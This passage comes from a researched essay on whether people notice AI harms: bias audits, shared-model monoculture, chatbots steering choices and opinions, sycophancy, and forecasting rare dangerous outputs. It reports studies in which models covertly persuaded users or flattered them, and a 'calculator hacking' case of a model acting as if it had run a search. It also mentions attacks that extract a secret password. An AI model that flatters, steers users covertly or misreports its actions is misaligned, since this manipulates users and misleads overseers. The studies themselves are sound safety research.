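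Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and usually much less. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the models just copied the style of the request, at least as far as complexity is concerned. A model could still respond to a casual tone that these measures don't capture.

In a further test, the researchers told the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. The name had almost no effect. An auditor who had changed only the names would have found no bias, even though the model replied differently to the two writing styles. A paired audit can therefore rule out bias only in response to the cue that the auditor changed.

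Some researchers look for bias in how a model works towards an answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they reply. Several models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote more when a task paired groups with words that went against a stereotype. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a reversed or inconsistent pattern, probably because its safety training made it flag or refuse some pairings.

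No user would notice a slightly longer chain of reasoning, but the extra length harms no one. It could mean that the model is correcting itself. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models match words to groups, with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning reduced some of the bias the test measures.

### Why one shared model makes a small bias matter more

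If a model recommends 48% of one group for interviews instead of 50%, 20,000 out of a million applicants from that group miss an interview they would otherwise have had. The loss would be just as large if a thousand separate employers all had the same two-point bias, but separate employers usually make different mistakes.

Suppose 100 lenders each misjudge applicants from a certain town by about 4 points, some too harshly and others too generously. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average will typically be wrong by only 0.4 points (4 divided by the square root of 100). If all 100 switch to one model with an error of 4 points, the average will be wrong by the full 4 points, and an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses will be refused by the next one too.

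Human judges can share a prejudice too, and averaging doesn't remove it. A shared model that is less prejudiced than the people it replaces would improve decisions everywhere at once. How the model compares with human judges therefore depends on how much human errors vary. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. The employers differed greatly in how much they discriminated, so an applicant turned away by one might be treated better by another.

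Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without any bias against a group. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its recruiter's ranking instead, it would often get the recruiter's first choice, because the other firm would have hired someone else.

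Under fairly mild assumptions, they proved that some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm prefers to use them whatever the other does, yet both firms end up worse off on average than if both had kept their own recruiters. This paradox disappears if the algorithm is sufficiently more accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm in such markets seems not to be "a grave risk to the overall welfare". But a small total loss can still fall mostly on the same people.

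In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate CVs and imagined firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). If all 20 used one model's ranking for the same kind of job, 75% would get none. When the firms used a mixture of models, about 20% still got none. Some of these applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job, but the models also shared mistakes. On a multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so using different providers only partly protects applicants.

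Kim and colleagues also found an advantage to firms sharing a model. In their simulation of a whole job market, where each firm had one post to fill, applicants who found a job got one they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The most favoured applicants received several offers and could choose between them.

Bone and colleagues measured how a shared bias adds to this exclusion. They had ten openly available models choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. Raw models, which only predict text, excluded 5.6%. After the further training that turns such models into assistants,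 they excluded 17.3%.

Most of that increase came from closer agreement about who was better qualified, which isn't a bias. But the trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten became harsher towards older applicants during training. These were fairly small models working from short profiles rather than full CVs, so the percentages may not apply to real hiring.

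Bias is easier to detect and correct when lenders share a model. To detect a two-point bias in each of 100 lenders with separate models, an auditor would need about 9,800 answers per group from each lender. If all the lenders use the same model in the same way, she needs only about 9,800 per group in total, and one repair corrects the bias for all of them.

### Artificial requests and harmless gaps

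A fair objection to these audits is that real people don't write like the people in them. Human raters gave Van Koevering and Field's rewritten requests an average of 3.84 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.37 for genuine ones. Hedges such as "maybe" appeared in only 5.1% of sentences in one collection of real requests, and tag questions such as "isn't it?" in fewer than 1%. The rewritten requests packed these features together, so the difference for a typical woman is probably smaller than the one Van Koevering and Field measured. Mahajan's audit used invented Indians, who are even more artificial than the rewritten requests.

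Artificial requests can also conceal a bias. A model that has learned to respond carefully to "I am Black" may pass an audit based on that sentence and still answer differently when a request is written in a dialect. The best remedy is probably to start from real requests and change as little as possible, as Choukhmane and colleagues did, and to test several cues for the same group.

The objection that some gaps do no harm is harder to answer in general, because a large enough audit will detect differences too small to matter. In Mahajan's 23,310 answers that named a district, the model assigned women 1.1% more initial wealth than men, a statistically significant gap of only about 100 rupees. Plainer emails might also be better emails. But Dunham (2026) reported in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that when the Johns Hopkins researchers asked an AI judge which replies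 seemed more authoritative and competent, it mostly chose those written for the male-associated requests. An AI judge may share the bias of the models it judges, so a test with human colleagues would be more convincing.

For a woman with $100,000 in savings, the 0.54-point gap in American investment advice means $540 less in stock funds. If stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than safer investments, she loses about $27 a year on average. Few people would complain about that, but across ten million such women the loss would be $270 million a year.

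Before she starts, an auditor has to decide how small a gap would be harmful enough to fix, because the number of answers she needs depends on it. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference in interview rates takes about 9,800 answers per group, while detecting a half-point difference takes about 157,000. If a half-point difference would matter, an audit of 9,800 answers per group that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is fair.

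## Can people tell when a chatbot is shifting their choices or opinions?

An auditor can measure a model's bias by sending it thousands of requests, but that won't show how its answers affect people. Someone who buys a book on a chatbot's advice doesn't know what she would have bought on neutral advice. She can give a reason for her choice, but it may well have come from the chatbot. To find out how often a chatbot changes people's choices, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of it and compare what they choose. They can then ask the participants whether they noticed any influence.

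### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports such a test with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one to receive after the study. The system treated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, without telling most participants. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

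| Group | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | Tried to talk people into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
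| Hidden persuasion | Tried to persuade without letting it show | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot didn't significantly change how often people picked one, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them nearly tripled the rate. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less effective, which suggests that a company has to give up some influence to stay unnoticed.

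The chatbots rarely told outright lies about the sponsored books. They described these books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, while adding caveats to the others or dismissing them briefly and flatly. Participants were most likely to take a sponsored book when the chatbot had criticized or neglected the alternatives, though this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A customer may discount gushing praise, but she would need to see a neutral chatbot's descriptions to notice that this one had undersold the other four books.

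### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The score therefore depends on both sensing bias and identifying which books were favoured.

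In the hidden-persuasion group, only 14.6% of participants sensed any bias, but when those participants picked the books they thought were being promoted, 68% of their picks were correct on average. In the persuasive-chat group, 22.3% sensed bias, and 80.1% of their picks were correct. People who became suspicious were fairly good at naming the promoted books, so most of the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all.

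Even the 14.6% overstates how often people noticed hidden persuasion, because some people suspect bias whatever the system does. In the search and neutral-chat groups, those who reported bias got 24.4% and 37.6% of their picks right. Dividing the groups' detection scores by these figures implies that about 12% and 10% of participants had reported bias. Those reports were partly right, since both systems did show sponsored books first. But if one in ten customers had already been suspicious, a company that then heard suspicions from one in seven would have little reason to conclude that its chatbot had started to persuade people.

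Even when covert persuasion has a large effect, it shows up only when groups are compared. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, about 180 people per group would be enough to detect the difference between 40.7% and 26.8%. Roughly 14 in every 100 people in the hidden-persuasion group took a sponsored book because of the persuasion, but nobody who took one could tell whether she was among them.

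It is less clear that the participants lost anything. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched the participant's request, so they were probably about as suitable as the rest. A company promoting an inferior product could do more harm. But people spending their own money on something expensive might look harder for bias than participants did in this 11-minute study, where the book was free and they were asked not to look the books up elsewhere.

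### Labels that don't register

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the "Sponsored" labels and the warning, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a 15-point drop to a slight rise, so labels may help somewhat. This group's low detection score is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice. Some participants might also have reasonably reported no bias because the system was open about its promotions, and they would have scored zero.

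An older, smaller experiment found something similar. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that either showed no advertisements or included them in its answers, with or without a disclosure. About half of the people shown the disclosure still didn't notice any advertisements. Participants rated answers with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements.

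### Biased suggestions for an essay

Choosing a book takes minutes, and the buyer at least knows she has made a choice, but people can change an opinion without deciding to. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested whether a writing assistant could change people's opinions this way, in two experiments involving 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published their paper in March 2026, and Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes the experiments.

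In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, each about 24 words long and always in favour of testing, which they could accept or ignore. Those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

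The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received biased suggestions, this time from GPT-4, shifted towards the views those suggestions favoured, while the others' opinions didn't change. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

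The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This is a harder problem than failing to notice the bias, because people who know a source is biased still have to correct for how much it has influenced them, and they have no way to measure that.

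The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so the effect may fade. Part of it may also come from participants wanting to sound consistent with the essay they had just written.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed people for longer. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and talked about four others with a second chatbot without discussing morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating of an act was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below.

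Among the 47 people who returned after about two weeks, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 right after it and 6.8 when they returned. Ratings it had tried to raise averaged 3.2, 4.4 and 4.7, though these figures come from only 26 people. Ratings of the other acts didn't change significantly.

These numbers are hard to trust fully because the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have tended to move by chance. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will tend to give a lower one the next time without any persuasion, and an unusually low rating will tend to rise. The comparison condition can't rule this explanation out, because ratings of the acts in it averaged close to the middle of the scale, where such movements mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but choosing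 the direction at random would have been more convincing.

The evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is even weaker. The researchers inferred that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them because participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

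### Five days of advice

Most people return to the same assistant many times, which could make them warier or more trusting. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no information about the user.

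In all three groups, people felt slightly closer to the chatbot as the days went by, rated it as slightly more competent and useful, and became slightly more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of the results, and people whose chatbots had instructions to personalise were at first less inclined to take the advice. The version without personal information started afresh every day, so its competence ratings can't have risen because it got to know the user. People may have learned to use it better or become used to it.

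After the five days, participants also found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, and to tell it intimate things. But Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes to chatbots and to seeking advice, not opinions on matters such as politics. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so some of the changes may reflect the repeated questionnaires or the daily change of topic. Still, participants showed no sign of growing more guarded with practice. If trust generally rises with use, people will check a model less as it gains more opportunities to influence them.

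### Why slow change is harder to notice

Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could show that those opinions had changed. Hardly anyone keeps such a record of their own views. Even someone who did couldn't tell how much of a change was due to a chatbot, because people also change their minds after reading the news, talking to friends or thinking things over.

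Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot that leans slightly towards "yes" on some political question, and after a year 51% of them favour "yes", when otherwise 50% would have. That is a million more people in favour. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip a close election.

Now suppose that every user had kept a diary of her opinions, and that without the chatbot, 5 million would have switched to "yes" during the year and 5 million to "no". The chatbot raises the first number to 5.5 million and lowers the second to 4.5 million. If it never pushes anyone towards "no", a user whose diary shows a switch to "yes" has only a 1 in 11 chance of being someone the chatbot moved. The other half-million people it influenced would have switched to "no" without it, but their diaries show no change because they stayed at "yes".

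To detect the shift, researchers could randomly assign people to this chatbot or a neutral version and compare their opinions after a year. Random assignment matters because people who choose different chatbots may differ in other ways, and because both groups then live through the same news. By the usual formula, the researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. If they also recorded everyone's opinion at the start and compared the changes, they would need about 15,700 per group, assuming the same rate of ordinary mind-changing.

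### Higher ratings for worse advice

Users' ratings may not alert a provider to such harms, because flattery can lead people to rate a chatbot more highly. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

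The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or challenged it. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves as 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, were more willing to use it again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair".

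Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. The gap between a flattering adviser and an even-handed one may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, although the other two experiments used only disputes in which the forum had judged the person to be at fault.

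User ratings of a deployed model show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions at odds with their values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

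People choose whether to rate a conversation, so these ratings may not represent all users. A risky conversation also doesn't always end in harm. But Sharma and colleagues found some users who sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users give a thumbs-up based on how they feel about an answer at the time, before they have seen its consequences.

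A provider that trains its next model on such ratings may make that model more flattering and so raise satisfaction. Users sometimes object to blatant flattery, as they did with GPT-4o in April 2025. But milder flattery is more likely to please them, so a provider that tracks only satisfaction scores could mistake the harm for an improvement.

### Models told to persuade, and models as people use them

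In the experiments on books, essays and moral judgments, researchers told the models to push people in a particular direction. The results show what models can do when instructed, and that people often fail to notice, but they give no reason to think that an ordinary assistant secretly favours certain books. When the chatbots in the sponsored-book study had no such instruction, they described sponsored and other books in much the same way, and people chose sponsored ones only slightly more often than they would have at random.

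The 11 models endorsed users' behaviour by default, so the evidence of flattery doesn't depend on such instructions. The chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to flatter, but Cheng and colleagues checked that it endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do. This makes the study closer to everyday use than the others, though it measured people's judgments and intentions straight after one conversation.

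Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, also found a slant that nobody had asked for. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced a second version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Readers, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the writers of the AI-assisted versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident.

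Most of the writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they edited its paragraphs only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up study, a warning about the distortion made no reliable difference. A shift of 4.5 points is too small to see in one paragraph. The writers also had good reasons to like the AI versions, which were clearer and more informative. The study measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions became more extreme. Williams-Ceci's results make it reasonable to worry that they did, but the AI suggestions in that research were deliberately one-sided.

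There is good evidence that deployed models flatter people and make their opinions sound stronger, but much less evidence that they have changed what large numbers of people believe. None of these studies followed users of an ordinary assistant for months and compared their opinions with those of a randomly assigned comparison group, so they could all have missed a small, lasting influence.

The objection is also less reassuring about the future, because a company can easily instruct a chatbot to persuade. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI services, though that doesn't mean any of them conceals it. A provider can change a chatbot's instructions at any time, and users normally can't read them.

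## How do dangerous but rare outputs escape notice?

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10 million conversations. A service with a billion conversations a day will produce about 100 such answers daily, but someone who has ten conversations a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, to get one. The danger might be obvious to anyone who read the answer, but almost no user ever will. A person can therefore learn next to nothing about failures this rare from even years of good experience with a model.

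### What a clean test can rule out

Providers test their models before release, but on a tiny scale compared with actual use. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

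A thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion conversations. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million tests without a failure.

OpenAI has tested on a much larger scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit of real conversations found none. A rate just below that would still mean almost 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. They acknowledge that a simulation of one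 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of such a failure appearing is about 10%.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that turns up no harmful answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely each request was to produce the harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. One way to do this is to send the same request many times, but it takes less computation to choose one specific harmful answer and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. This works even for an answer with a one-in-a-billion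 chance of appearing.

Many harmful requests that a model seems to handle safely still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without using tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge classified the answers, and with so many attempts, even a few mistakes could inflate these figures.

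If people send *n* requests with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

The product on the right is the chance that every request gets a harmless answer. The riskiest requests often account for most of the total risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer. If 999 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and one request has a 1% chance, the total risk is about 1.1%, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from that one request. Small risks can also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance, the total risk is about 63%.

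The riskiest requests in a billion are probably missing from a test set of a thousand, so Jones and colleagues had to estimate their probabilities by extrapolation. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. If *S* is the share of requests that score above a given level, then among the riskiest requests

log *S* ≈ *a* × score + *b*,

which is a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data, though not for all. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. Setting *S* to 1/100,000, for example, gives the score that only one request in 100,000 would exceed.

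In the invented example below, a tester has measured the first two rows, where the odds against a harmful answer drop from nine zeros to six. If the later rows follow such a straight line, each further tenfold step cuts the number of zeros by another third.

| Share of requests at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | measured |
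| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |

In this case, an ordinary test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but 100,000 requests would probably include one with a real chance of producing a harmful answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

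The forecasts for the riskiest single request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter more because they may lead a provider to release an unsafe model, while those that are too high create some unnecessary work. The forecasts for the riskiest request were off by a factor of about 50 when averaged on a logarithmic scale, but most of the probabilities were so small that the average error was under two percentage points.

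Most of these tests counted only one exact answer, but a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, the raw versions of both and, in the smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All date from 2024, and providers have since replaced them several times. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times as large as the test sets, so a forecast from a thousand requests to a billion would extend the line much further than anyone has checked.

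A later test on other models was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took requests marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. One forecast was about 60 times too low, though Schwarzer and Niekum chose that case to illustrate a large error.

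In that case they had split one collection of requests at random, so a change in what people ask can't explain the error. One possible cause is that a small test set can miss a rare kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 contained an optimised attack, so a deployment of 891 prompts usually included at least one, but a test set of 44 usually had none. When the test set had none, the line fitted to it described only the milder prompts.

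Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a given substance from the same instructions, so the requests were probably more alike than those from real users. This may be why the team's forecasts were more often too high than too low.

### Who is able to report a rare failure

If a forecast is too low, a provider may still hear about the failure from the people it affects. In the volunteer's dilemma, someone usually reports even when the group is very large. But only the few people who receive a rare output can report it, and they may be less able or willing to than almost anyone else.

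Someone in a crisis may tell only a chatbot about it, so nobody else can notice a harmful reply. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a 29-year-old American woman confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents had noticed that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but assumed she was worried about finding a job. A person with delusions may also be unable to recognise a harmful answer, because an answer that confirms the delusion will seem correct.

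A child may not know what a good answer would look like, or may not want a parent to see the conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a teen mode for ChatGPT that is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested it for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alerts came.

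An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the test, saying that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account and that most of the tests may have finished before then (reported in 凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent could miss a crisis in the first few hours after switching on the alerts.

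A user who wanted a harmful answer has the least reason to report it. If someone persuades a model to help him make a weapon, a fix would stop the model from helping him again. In the notation of the volunteer's dilemma, his benefit *b* from a fix is negative, so he wouldn't report the failure even if reporting took no effort.

### Counting people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) put the numbers at about 1.2 million and slightly under 600,000. DoNews reported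 on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI now counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares were unchanged, the numbers would be about 1.8 million and 840,000. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can greatly change the results.

These figures measure the state that users are in, not how often the model failed them. A conversation about suicide counts towards the 0.15% whether ChatGPT directs the user to a crisis line or does harm. OpenAI estimated that its improvements had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it didn't give the rate itself. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on these subjects, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI had selected those conversations because they were likely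 to go wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

If the model responded properly to 99.9% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, it would still fail 1,200 of them. That is 1.5 of every million users, given 800 million users in total, so a random sample of 100,000 users would contain about 150 people who showed these signs but probably none whom the model failed.

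A tester can find such failures with far fewer tests by focusing on conversations with people in crisis. By the rule of three, 3,000 of these tests without a failure would show that the model fails fewer than one in a thousand people in crisis. Showing the same with randomly chosen users would take about two million tests without a failure. But the provider first has to identify the conversations with people in crisis, and automated monitors make mistakes when they look for something this rare.

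### When real use differs from the tests

Even a test focused on people in crisis can mislead if its conversations don't resemble the ones they have. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its latest Claude models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In tests with longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. Opus 4.5's share of poor responses was therefore about ten times as high in the longer conversations.

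The two tests used different scenarios, and the longer one had broader standards, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so length alone may not explain the gap. Neither percentage is a failure rate for real users. But a provider that tested only single messages would have seen much better results, and more tests of the same kind would have made it more confident in them.

Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

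The choice of test requests also affects results for more recent models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten openly available models produce excessively long replies, which are costly rather than dangerous.

One method finds rare cases in stages. A tester might take the tenth of prompts that produce the longest replies, generate variations on them, and then select the tenth of those variations with the longest replies. Three stages reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 replies, but the estimates varied substantially with how the researchers generated prompts. They caution against treating the results as the rates at which these events occur in real use.

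A set of test requests can closely resemble real use and still miss rare dangerous answers. Suppose one request in a million is of a new kind that gets a dangerous answer 10% of the time. A sample of 1,000 real requests would almost certainly contain none of these, so a tester comparing it with last year's requests would see no difference. A billion requests would include about 1,000 of them and lead to about 100 dangerous answers. Schwarzer and Niekum proved more generally that, however similar two sets of requests are by standard measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

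Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and acknowledge they didn't study what happens otherwise. People who want harmful answers are especially likely to break this assumption, because they keep changing their requests until something works. When Schwarzer and Niekum based their forecasts only on the mildest type of attack in the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

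Some evidence suggests that ordinary use changes little enough for old conversations to help predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues used simulations based on conversations with earlier models to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways. Their worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. But most of their largest errors arose because the simulation didn't accurately reproduce the software around the model. With a perfect copy of that software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

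This is reassuring about failures common enough to be counted, from one release to the next. Even for these, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though it usually did better where a rate had changed a lot. The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to models with substantially new abilities.

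A change too small to affect any of those 20 rates could still make a large difference to a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecasts as people's requests change. A provider might then notice a new kind of risky request before it produces a dangerous answer.

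## Who would notice quiet sabotage in work done by AI agents?

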